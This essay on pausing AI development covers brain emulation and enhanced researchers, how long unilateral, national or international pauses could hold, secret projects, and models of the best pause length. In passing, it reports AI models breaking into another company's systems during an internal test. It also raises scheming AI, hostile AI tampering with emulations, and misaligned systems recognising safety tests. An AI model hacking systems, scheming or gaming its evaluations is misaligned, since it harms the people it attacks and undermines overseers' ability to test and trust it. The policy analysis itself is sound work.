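If engineers could run a model of a researcher's brain on a computer, they could copy it, perhaps run the copies somewhat faster than real time, and test changes meant to make them more intelligent.

To emulate a human brain, scientists would have to record how neurons behave in living brains, map the wiring of a dead one, and build a model that reproduces both. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. They found that nobody had yet recorded every signal from every neuron in any animal's brain. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, while the best recordings of a worm with about 300 cover half of them for a few minutes.

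Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly brain or a similarly small one within three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic date for a human brain is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) also puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". The two estimates aren't independent, because Schons led a 2025 report that one of the institute's scientists helped to write. An earlier estimate by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), gave about a 50% chance of human brain emulation by 2064.

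If brain emulation arrives by Schons's optimistic date, ten years of research by emulated people would end in the late 2050s, only a few years before the 36-year programme. Even that date depends on the first emulations being useful researchers, which he doesn't expect. They would probably combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't have any one scientist's knowledge or personality.

Emulated brains might also be unable to learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) notes that most current brain models hold the connections between neurons fixed, whereas a living brain changes them constantly. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but nobody can do alignment research without forming new memories. The rules by which connections change over hours and days are still poorly understood.

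Greenblatt and Larsen give a much shorter estimate in their roadmap. They suggest, with "very low confidence", that emulation might take three to five years once fairly powerful AI exists, given huge amounts of AI labour, possibly trillions of dollars, and government help. They think it would be very hard to achieve in the one to three years that the US government might provide, and almost hopeless for a company acting alone.

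*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that superintelligent AI could achieve whole brain emulation in about a year or somewhat more. The remaining delays would be physical. Working out how neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, partly because neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. These steps mostly have to happen in sequence, so they would take 7 to 20 months in total if little goes wrong.

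Schons doubts that AI would save so much time. The process has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many can go no faster than the chemistry allows. His doubts are a stronger objection to the one-year estimate than to the roadmap's, which allows time for several failures. Neither short estimate is based on experience with a working method, even in mice.

Emulations would also be expensive. The 2026 memo estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. At its central estimate of $40,000 an hour, one emulation would cost about $350 million a year. Even at five times human speed, the fastest speed it describes as likely, each year of one person's thinking would cost about $70 million. At that price, a government could afford to emulate a few dozen exceptional researchers, but not thousands.

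### Relying on AI to avoid relying on AI

The one-year and three-to-five-year estimates both depend on AI that a strict halt would forbid. People who want enhanced researchers because they don't trust AI to solve alignment would first have to build powerful AI and trust it to work on human brains. If that AI were trustworthy, they might do better to use it for alignment research directly.

Relying on AI to develop emulation isn't entirely circular, because emulation is easier to check than a theory of alignment. People can see whether an emulated mouse finds its way through a maze as the original did. An AI could also be honest without having the judgement a handoff requires. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest first using contained AI to produce systems that don't scheme, then having those systems work on emulation. Emulated people could then make the judgements that people didn't want to leave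 to the AI.

That would be useful if researchers could rule out scheming but couldn't make AI good at open-ended research, the ability Greenblatt and Larsen most expect it to lack. If they couldn't rule out scheming, emulation would be dangerous too. The 2026 memo compares an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to a person on long-term medication, recognisably the same but with altered emotions and personality. A hostile AI could introduce such changes on purpose, and a few weeks of tests might miss them.

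Another reason Benson-Tilsen considers emulation riskier than the biological methods is that a partly successful emulation could itself be a major advance in AI, and the skull wouldn't limit its size as it does a brain's. An emulated person would also be at the mercy of whoever owned the computer.

Biological enhancement depends less on advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI built for biotechnology might speed it up, and MIRI's draft agreement would allow AI made for particular jobs. In the optimistic case, such AI might shorten the five years of development, but not the twenty years the children need to grow up.

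### Whether cleverer people would make AI safer

More intelligence could make the danger worse, since intelligent people are building the AI that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Enhanced people might be better at improving AI, evading a ban or seizing power, and they might decide that waiting was a mistake. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen concludes that enhancement would probably reduce the risk, and invites counterarguments.

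People who fear more intelligent researchers need some reason to think that the present level of intelligence is about right, since few of them would expect the world to handle AI better if everyone became less intelligent. They could answer that a small group with a large advantage can do harm that a general increase in ability would not.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", meaning that even the cleverest share everyone else's basic social motives. They would choose people who were already visibly altruistic, enhance them gradually and put them in institutions with good incentives. They accept that it is reasonable to fear a power grab by the enhanced people, but think this is easier to prevent than a takeover by an AI whose motives nobody understands. Their safeguards suit adults better than embryos, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic.

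Alignment may need people with different starting assumptions more than it needs people with higher IQs. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's update gives the example of Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré, who had many of the ideas behind special relativity before Einstein did but were too attached to older notions of space and time to take the last step. The same participant guesses that only 10 to 20 people have developed original approaches to the core problem, and thinks that success within ten years is possible. Another suggests trying a training programme of several years before concluding that present researchers can't solve alignment.

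These alternatives are cheaper than enhancement and could begin immediately, so a long pause should include them in any case. They don't fully address the objection from Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt anyone could tell which of the new approaches was right.

Enhancement leaves a version of that problem too. If researchers far more intelligent than anyone alive announced that they had solved alignment, governments would have to decide whether to end the pause based on work that ordinary experts might not be able to check. Governments would be in much the same position as people preparing a handoff to AI, though with better grounds for trust, since they could know the researchers for decades and would share a human nature with them. But well-meaning researchers can still make mistakes, and a wrong first attempt would be as fatal from them as from anyone else.

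## How long a pause could hold

Waiting for enhanced researchers would take more than thirty years, while AI companies' pauses so far have lasted weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

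How long a pause could last depends mainly on who takes part. A company or country that pauses alone can stop only until its rivals catch up. An international agreement doesn't have that limit, but governments can leave it and secret projects can get around it.

### One company

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that paused alone would therefore have a few months at most before a rival caught up. If all the leading American companies paused together, they would have perhaps 6 to 12 months before the best Chinese models caught up.

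In the autumn of 2026, several writers disagreed about when a company should use such a lead. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticises the view that a company which takes the danger seriously must stop immediately, whatever its rivals do, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to agree to pause for the length of their joint lead over everyone else. He argues that they should wait until the last moment, when they can study AI on the brink of superintelligence, because a company that stops now uses up its lead on weaker models.

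The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving replied three days later that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop capability research on terms it sets, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows.

Whether this is a good bet depends on how much more productive alignment research will be later. Suppose a company pauses for one month to see whether its rivals follow. If they do, everybody pauses for a year and the company keeps its lead, so it gains 12 months of research at today's speed. If they don't, it gains one month of research at today's speed but loses one month later, when AI might make the same researchers three times as productive. That is a net loss of two months at today's speed. On these numbers, the one-month pause is worth trying if the chance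 that rivals follow is above one in seven. If later research is ten times as productive, the chance must be above about 43%.

Irving concedes that a conditional pause isn't simply easier to ask for than an unconditional one. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others had followed, and he says companies tend not to act on such evidence. For instance, a rival might announce a pause but continue its small experiments.

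In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the remaining hope lies in using a lead well. But he expects reasonable unilateral stops to help with that too, though he isn't sure.

Another objection is that Alexander's backup plan makes the race worse. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that a company racing to build a lead for later safety work acts much like one that just wants to win. Carlsmith adds that if every company races ahead, even to gain a lead it can then give up, no company may gain much of a lead. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among safety-minded companies, and he accepts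 that those companies might fail to agree.

Alexander's plan would get more research out of each month, but only if the company still had a lead when the time came and was willing to give it up. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect whoever is winning the race to be far ahead or to slow down alone.

### One country

The United States could pause without China for roughly the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's estimate. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated about six months. Both figures are rough judgements, and the American lead could disappear much sooner if somebody stole an American company's best model.

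Carlsmith thinks a government that banned dangerous AI development and seriously enforced the ban could deter most of it within its borders, much as governments already restrict work on chemical and biological weapons. He is much less optimistic about restraining a rival state.

Lifland wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is Irving's conditional pause on a national scale. The time available is short, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took almost five years to sign a nuclear test ban treaty after starting talks in 1958.

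Countries may have more reason to cooperate than people usually assume when they talk about an arms race. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of extinction is 50% if your own country rushes to superintelligence and gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that is sure whether its rival will rush or wait does better to do the same.

If a country cared only about extinction and would win any race it joined, waiting would be better unless its rival was more than 80% likely to rush. At exactly 80%, waiting carries the same 50% risk as rushing (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%). A strong wish to win, or to keep the other side from winning, would lower that threshold. A government that didn't believe in the danger would rush anyway. Carlsmith also warns that expecting a rival to cheat can be self-fulfilling.

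### American politics

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies deciding for themselves when to slow down.

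Carlsmith thinks it would be reasonable to ban dangerous AI development until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. That was far more than AI companies had to do when he wrote in March 2026. He considers strict domestic regulation fairly likely as AI becomes more clearly transformative, but isn't sure it would be strict enough. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models, but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

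Any such rule would also have to survive a change of government. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and his administration has generally opposed strict regulation of AI.

Surveys usually find that more Americans are worried about AI than excited by it, but people who are worried today might not support a pause for ten years.

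### How agreements collapse

An international agreement could outlast any country's lead, but every year brings some chance that it will break down. If that chance stays the same:

chance of lasting t years = (1 − yearly chance of collapse)ᵗ

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years | Even odds of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 82% | 55% | 34 years |
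| 5% | 90% | 60% | 21% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 4% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 64% | 11% | 0.1% | 3.1 years |

Nobody has a good estimate of the yearly chance that a pause would collapse, but modest assumptions are enough to put it at 5%. If the United States had a 10% chance of withdrawing in each four-year presidential term, and China were equally likely to leave, those two risks alone would add up to about 5% a year. For a pause to have a 90% chance of lasting thirty years, the yearly risk would have to be about a third of 1%.

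The risk of collapse probably wouldn't stay constant. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the ten-year slowdown, points out that countries' ability to enforce the agreement would be weakest at the start, when they needed it most, and would grow as AI improved. Reliable lie detectors would help a lot, because officials who refused to prove they weren't cheating would need an excuse. If the chance of collapse were 10% a year for three years and 2% a year after that, the agreement would have a 63% chance of lasting ten years and a 42% chance of lasting thirty. With a steady 5% risk each year, the ten-year chance would be about the same, but the thirty-year chance would be half as high.

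Support could also fade as the research succeeds. Carlsmith notes that during a pause, people go on dying of causes that safe superintelligence might prevent, and other threats to the world remain. He estimates that to be worthwhile, another year of waiting must lower the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The first few years would probably lower it by much more than that, but later years might not, and governments would then have less reason to continue the pause.

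If a pause collapsed, the world could end up worse off than if it had never paused, because the race might resume with far more chips. Larsen's best guess is that a tenth as much computing power would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval from 3.5 to 8. By the same ratio, developers who resumed with ten times the computing power could make a year's worth of rapid progress in two months.

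### How secret projects catch up

Governments can find most chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, and inspectors could trace chips elsewhere through manufacturers' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would find 98.5% of chips. The remaining 1.5% matters more each year, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

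If algorithms improve threefold a year, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft assumes, a fixed limit on computing power allows about 59,000 times as much effective computation after ten years (3¹⁰). The result is extremely sensitive to the rate. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, halving every 8 months gives a factor of about 33,000, halving every 5 months gives about 17 million, and halving every 14 months gives about 380.

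The current rate may be higher still. Cotra estimates that algorithms at Anthropic now improve two to three times as fast as they did before October 2025. At twice the 2024 rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would halve every four months and fall by a factor of about a billion in ten years. A pause would slow this progress by an unknown amount, since companies would do less capability research and have fewer chips for experiments.

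Governments could tighten the limits to compensate, but if they cut the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100 chips to a third each year, it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. After that, only the draft's restrictions on research could keep the limit effective.

Carlsmith calculates that, on the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the times would be a little over one year and a little over two. The project would then be at the level where the leader stopped, which might be well short of superintelligence. These times also assume that the project's algorithms keep improving at the full rate. A small project would have few chips for experiments and would probably progress much more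 slowly, which helps explain why *AI 2040* expects a secret project to need more than a decade.

Larsen says members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very uncertain about them. The team's scenario also depends on countries eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent model theft. If countries couldn't prevent theft, each advance they approved would also help the projects they were trying to stop.

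Reviewing new models could also help secret projects. Carlsmith worries that if an American developer had to show its methods to an international body, staff who secretly worked for China could pass them on. A complete halt would avoid this risk.

Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret projects anywhere with high confidence would quickly become frightening in itself. He also worries that enforcing a pause could concentrate power, particularly if one country enforced it through military dominance or all AI development moved into a single project.

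### Earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have halted research before, usually for months or a few years.

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The halt ended in February 1975, when scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety rules. The halt worked, but the biologists' problem was easier than alignment. They could contain a risky organism in a secure laboratory or use a strain too weak to survive outside it, and the organism wouldn't try to deceive them, as an AI might.

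The United States stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, in October 2014. It lifted the halt in December 2017 after adopting a new procedure for reviewing such experiments. The halt lasted just over three years, but it covered only American government money, so it is weak evidence of whether rival countries could keep one another from doing the work.

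Nuclear testing is a closer comparison. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which is still in force. A pause that collapses can therefore lead to a more durable one. But nuclear explosions are far easier to detect than research on algorithms, and all three countries had the bomb by 1963.

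### Whether a pause could last for decades

Some restraint has lasted much longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though many more could have built them. Nobody is known to have cloned a human child in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born. Carlsmith also borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, the Allied effort in the Second World War, which mobilised 60 to 80 million people and cost about six trillion of today's dollars. He thinks people who dismiss an international pause focus too much on present politics, which could change drastically as AI becomes more powerful and its dangers more obvious.

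Some people worry that a pause would last too long. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI's rapid progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would break that momentum, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. If so, a pause would become easier to maintain once investors had left, at least until a government decided to fund the work itself. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) considers an extremely long stop unlikely. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing help in case they can never get warm again.

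Past examples of lasting restraint give less support for a long AI pause than they seem to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons, whereas an AI pause would require the leaders in AI to stop. Human cloning offers a country no military advantage. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme for years. Carlsmith cites this case because the convention had no effective way to check compliance. Research on algorithms would be similarly easy to hide.

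Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer, by controlling chips and tightening those controls as algorithms improve. He thinks secret research on algorithms might make a decades-long pause impossible. The first years would probably be the most valuable for alignment, since researchers would take the easiest gains first.

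A pause of a few years therefore looks achievable if the United States and China both want it, and ten years is plausible but far from assured. Even with only a 2% chance of collapse each year, an agreement would have only slightly better than even odds of lasting thirty years. It would also need research restrictions that worked in countries that didn't trust each other.

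## Choosing a length when the difficulty is unknown

Governments that could sustain a pause for ten years would still have to decide whether to use all ten, without knowing how hard alignment is. Ending the pause too early would mean taking a risk that more research could have removed, but extending it too long would mean more deaths that safe superintelligence might have prevented.

### A simple model of the best length

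Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a probability r of causing a catastrophe, and that research during a pause cuts this risk by the same proportion every year. After T years the risk is r·e^(−kT), where a larger k means faster progress on safety. Suppose also that each year of waiting is as bad as adding c to the chance of catastrophe. The quantity to minimise is then:

expected loss = r·e^(−kT) + cT

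Another year is worth having as long as it lowers the risk by more than c. The pause should end when the two are equal, which gives:

best length = (1/k) × ln(kr/c)

If kr is less than c, even the start of a pause costs more than it gains, and the best length is zero.

The table uses a starting risk of 30%. Its main example sets c at 0.2 percentage points, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 point for how much another year must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. The last two columns use the ends of his range.

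| k | Yearly fall in risk | Best length (c = 0.2 points) | Risk left at the end | Best length (c = 0.1) | Best length (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 2.9 years | 0.1% | 3.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.3 | 26% | 13 years | 0.7% | 15 years | 7.3 years |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40 years | 4% | 54 years | 8.1 years |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | none | 30% | 81 years | none |

When safety improves quickly, researchers remove nearly all the risk in a few years and have little reason to extend the pause. When it improves more slowly, there is risk worth removing for longer, so the best pause is longer. But slower progress also makes each year of the pause less useful. In the main example, the best length peaks at about 55 years, when the risk falls by 1.8% a year, and drops to zero when the risk falls by less than about 0.7% a year. At 0.5% a year (k = 0.005), the first year would lower the risk by only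 0.15 points, less than the 0.2 points lost by delaying.

If all four values of k in the table seem equally likely, the best single length is about 18 years, which reduces the expected loss from 30% to 13.5%. The exact length hardly matters between 10 and 30 years, because the expected loss stays within 0.6 percentage points of that minimum. A five-year pause reduces the expected loss to 15.8%, and a six-month pause to 24.1%.

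The model overstates how steady progress would be. In Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, for instance, each extra year removes a smaller share of the remaining risk than the year before. Research may also be unable to reduce the risk below some level. The model also omits the option of never building superintelligence, which many people would prefer to accepting a 30% risk.

It also ignores the chance that the pause collapses. A collapse that only made development resume early would not change the length to aim for, because while the pause survived, each further day would be worth as much as before. But a collapse could be worse than a planned restart, since countries might resume in a hurry with more chips. If the pause had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse added 10 points to the risk, each year of waiting would add another 0.5 points to the risk. The best length would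 then fall from 40 years to 15 at k = 0.05, and from 13 years to 8.5 at k = 0.3.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees much greater harm in waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which is about when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people already alive count. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to cure disease and reverse ageing.

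Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between building superintelligence immediately and never building it, then building it would raise life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

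He then lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion each year, as in the simple model. In the same notation, his formula is:

best delay = (1/k) × ln(r(k + m₀) / (m₀ − m₁))

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 2.5%, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, about 0.07%. With these values, the model is close to the simple one with c set at 2.4 percentage points, twelve times the figure in the main example. With a starting risk of 30%, the best delay is 1.6 years at k = 2 and 4.6 years at k = 0.3. At the two slower rates, the best delay is zero.

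These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none | 58 years |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

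If people care 3% less about each successive year, the longest delay rises from 58 years to 825, because centuries of extra life are worth much less and there is less reason to hurry. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the longest delay falls to 335 years. These extremes require a 99% starting risk and almost no progress on safety. In the middle of the table, these assumptions change the delay by only a few years.

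Even the best delay can leave a high risk. In a version of the model that includes discounting, better lives and some risk aversion, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8.4 years, after which superintelligence would still have about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

### When to take the delay

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have AI capable of becoming superintelligent and then pausing briefly before putting it into full use. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such systems exist, for much the same reasons that Greenblatt and Larsen prefer a late pause.

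To work out how long that pause should be, he assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. Across eight scenarios, the best pauses range from zero to 6.3 years. Many last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when the assumed rate of progress drops. The results therefore depend heavily on his guesses about when research will slow down. If the fast phase lasted three years instead of four months, the recommended pause would probably be longer.

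A late pause also requires developers to stop at the right time. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* objects that nobody can pause instantly, so AI would keep getting more dangerous while the pause took effect. It also argues that a pause now would make another one later much more likely. Bostrom worries instead that people will decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Neither prediction has much evidence behind it, though the companies' pauses of a few weeks in 2026 at least suggest that one pause doesn't rule out others.

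### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom's death rate is too high for short delays. He assumes people have 40 years of life remaining and spreads their deaths evenly, so 2.5% die every year from the start. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The rate is this low because most people are young or middle-aged. With that rate in his formula, the best delay for a 30% risk and k = 0.3 is nearly nine years instead of 4.6. The true answer is somewhat below nine, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

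The most common objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that its model gives no weight to future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. One critic in the discussion of the paper argues that this choice determines the answer in advance, because if only the present generation counts and only AI can make it nearly immortal, then of course people should take enormous risks to build AI. According to another participant's summary, Jan Kulveit adds that people alive today want their children and humanity to survive, so even a view limited to existing people should count those wishes.

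Bostrom acknowledges the omission. He replies that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a moral view without endorsing it. His earlier papers took the opposite view, that even very long delays can be justified if they make extinction less likely. The critic answers that the paper often states its conclusions without saying that they depend on the moral view it assumes.

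Another participant tested how much the omission matters. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for existing people is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years. By the paper's formula, the extra time would reduce the chance of extinction from about 19% to 6%. The 11 years is the longest delay they would accept, which may not be the best one, but it shows that a modest concern for the future is enough to change Bostrom's answer from months to a decade.

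Counting future generations doesn't justify an endless pause either, because another disaster could destroy civilisation during it. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs that danger against the risk from AI, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Suppose that wars, engineered pandemics and other dangers have a 0.02% chance each year of permanently ending civilisation, and that this is the only drawback of waiting. In the simple model, the best pause would be 86 years at k = 0.05 and about 400 years at k = 0.005, and the longer pause would end with a 4% risk from AI remaining.

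Some readers also object that Bostrom treats death as the worst outcome, when whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Others think medicine could extend lives without superintelligence, which Bostrom agrees would justify a longer wait. In his calculations, some of the best pauses would last 20 to 40 years if ordinary medicine lowered death rates as much as superintelligence would. But he points out that progress against ageing has been slow.

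In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and by Bostrom's reasoning older people have more to gain than most from an early launch. The paper's formal conclusion is more cautious than Häggström's reading. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and a delay of several years is best in much of his table.

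### The danger of pausing for too long

Bostrom lists a pause that never ends among the ways a pause could go wrong. Matthew Barnett made this his main objection in the 2023 debate on pausing AI. He gave a 10–50% chance that governments would adopt restrictions with no fixed end that held back advanced AI for more than ten years.

Barnett's precedents include nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down its older reactors for three months, and the shutdown became part of a plan to close all the country's reactors. Building reactors remained legal in the United States, but regulation helped keep nuclear capacity almost flat after 1990. Barnett also thinks an AI pause would tend to be extended, because developers may never be able to prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions, and because letting companies use chips and algorithms looks more dangerous the longer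 they improve.

Bostrom describes another way this could happen. Leaders could keep postponing a restart, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water who decides to go in, but not yet, and decides the same thing a minute later. Even if each leader reasoned consistently, whoever was in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but that an international body with broad control over timing might not face any.

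In November 2026, wolajacy, who expects a pause to end the investment boom behind AI, argued that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate risk of extinction. Grace doubts that a pause would last that long. She says that if superintelligence would be so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thinks that those who fear development would never restart are assuming that people today are much more capable of acting than people in the future.

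Grace is more persuasive about a permanent end to AI than about a delay of decades. Companies could keep selling existing models during a pause, so they would retain some of their staff, chips and income, and governments would still want the technology for economic and military reasons. Barnett himself thinks that holding AI back for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because training it would become so cheap. But nuclear power shows that a country can neglect a useful technology for decades without anyone forgetting it.

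A pause that lasts ten years without an end date isn't necessarily too long, either. In the main example with k = 0.3, the best pause lasts 13 years. Continuing ten years longer would raise the expected loss by 1.4 points, while stopping ten years short would raise it by 11. On those numbers, Grace is right to worry much more about stopping AI too little than too much. But on Bostrom's assumptions, the best delay for the same risk is 4.6 years, and overshooting by ten years would be about as bad for existing people as not pausing at all.

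A pause that never ended would be a much larger loss. Suppose a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 5% if it ended as planned. If never building superintelligence is as bad as a catastrophe, the pause is worth starting only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 26%. If it is only half as bad, the limit is about 56%. Barnett's figures can't be compared directly with these limits, because most restrictions that lasted more than ten years would presumably still end.

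### Dates, renewals and conditions

The form of a pause affects both mistakes. A fixed end date protects best against a permanent ban, and it lets investors know when companies can train larger models again. But it doesn't change with what researchers learn. An 18-year pause, the best single length in the earlier example, would be 15 years too long if k were 2 and 22 years too short if k were 0.05. A known date also lets developers prepare for a race on the day the pause ends.

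Renewable terms let governments adjust the length of a pause as they learn more. In the same example, suppose they begin with a three-year pause and then learn the correct value of k. They could end the pause immediately if k were 2 or 0.005, and otherwise extend it to the best length for that value. The expected loss would be 11.5%, compared with 13.5% for a fixed 18-year pause. The two-point difference equals the loss from ten years of waiting.

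That calculation assumes that three years of research would reveal how fast the risk was falling. But experts disagree about whether the risk is closer to 1% or 99%, so a renewal might depend more on the latest election or the price of AI shares than on the research. The default rule therefore matters a lot. If the pause ends unless governments renew it, each deadline gives opponents a chance to block renewal. With an 85% chance of renewal every three years, the pause would have a 61% chance of lasting twelve years. If it continues unless governments end it, as in MIRI's draft agreement, it may never end.

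A restart condition is tied directly to the goal of safe systems. Bostrom favours a similar approach when he adds safety tests to his model. He argues that developers should decide in advance how they will respond to the results, not when they will launch. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly. Existing people do better with testing in both scenarios.

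The weakness is that passing the tests is limited evidence of safety. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe fails a test 10% of the time. It would pass ten independent tests in a row 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a system with a 1% risk. Ten straight passes would therefore raise the odds that a system is the safer one rather than the riskier one by a factor of only 2.6. Real tests could be even less informative if a misaligned system recognised them. A condition strict enough to rule out a dangerous system might never be met, as Barnett fears, but a looser condition might let a dangerous system through.

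Governments would probably do best to combine fixed terms with conditions. They would have to review the evidence at the end of each term, and conditions written in advance would make that evidence harder to ignore. They should agree on the conditions before the pause begins. Carlsmith warns that if countries concentrate on halting AI and leave the approval process for later, they may need one quite soon, because the halt may not last long.

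Decision-makers would still need a rule for when the evidence is unclear. If each year of pause loses 0.2 points, ending the pause too early is usually the worse mistake, so the pause should continue by default. If each year loses 2.4 points, Bostrom's figure, the pause should usually lapse unless researchers can show that the risk is still falling quickly.
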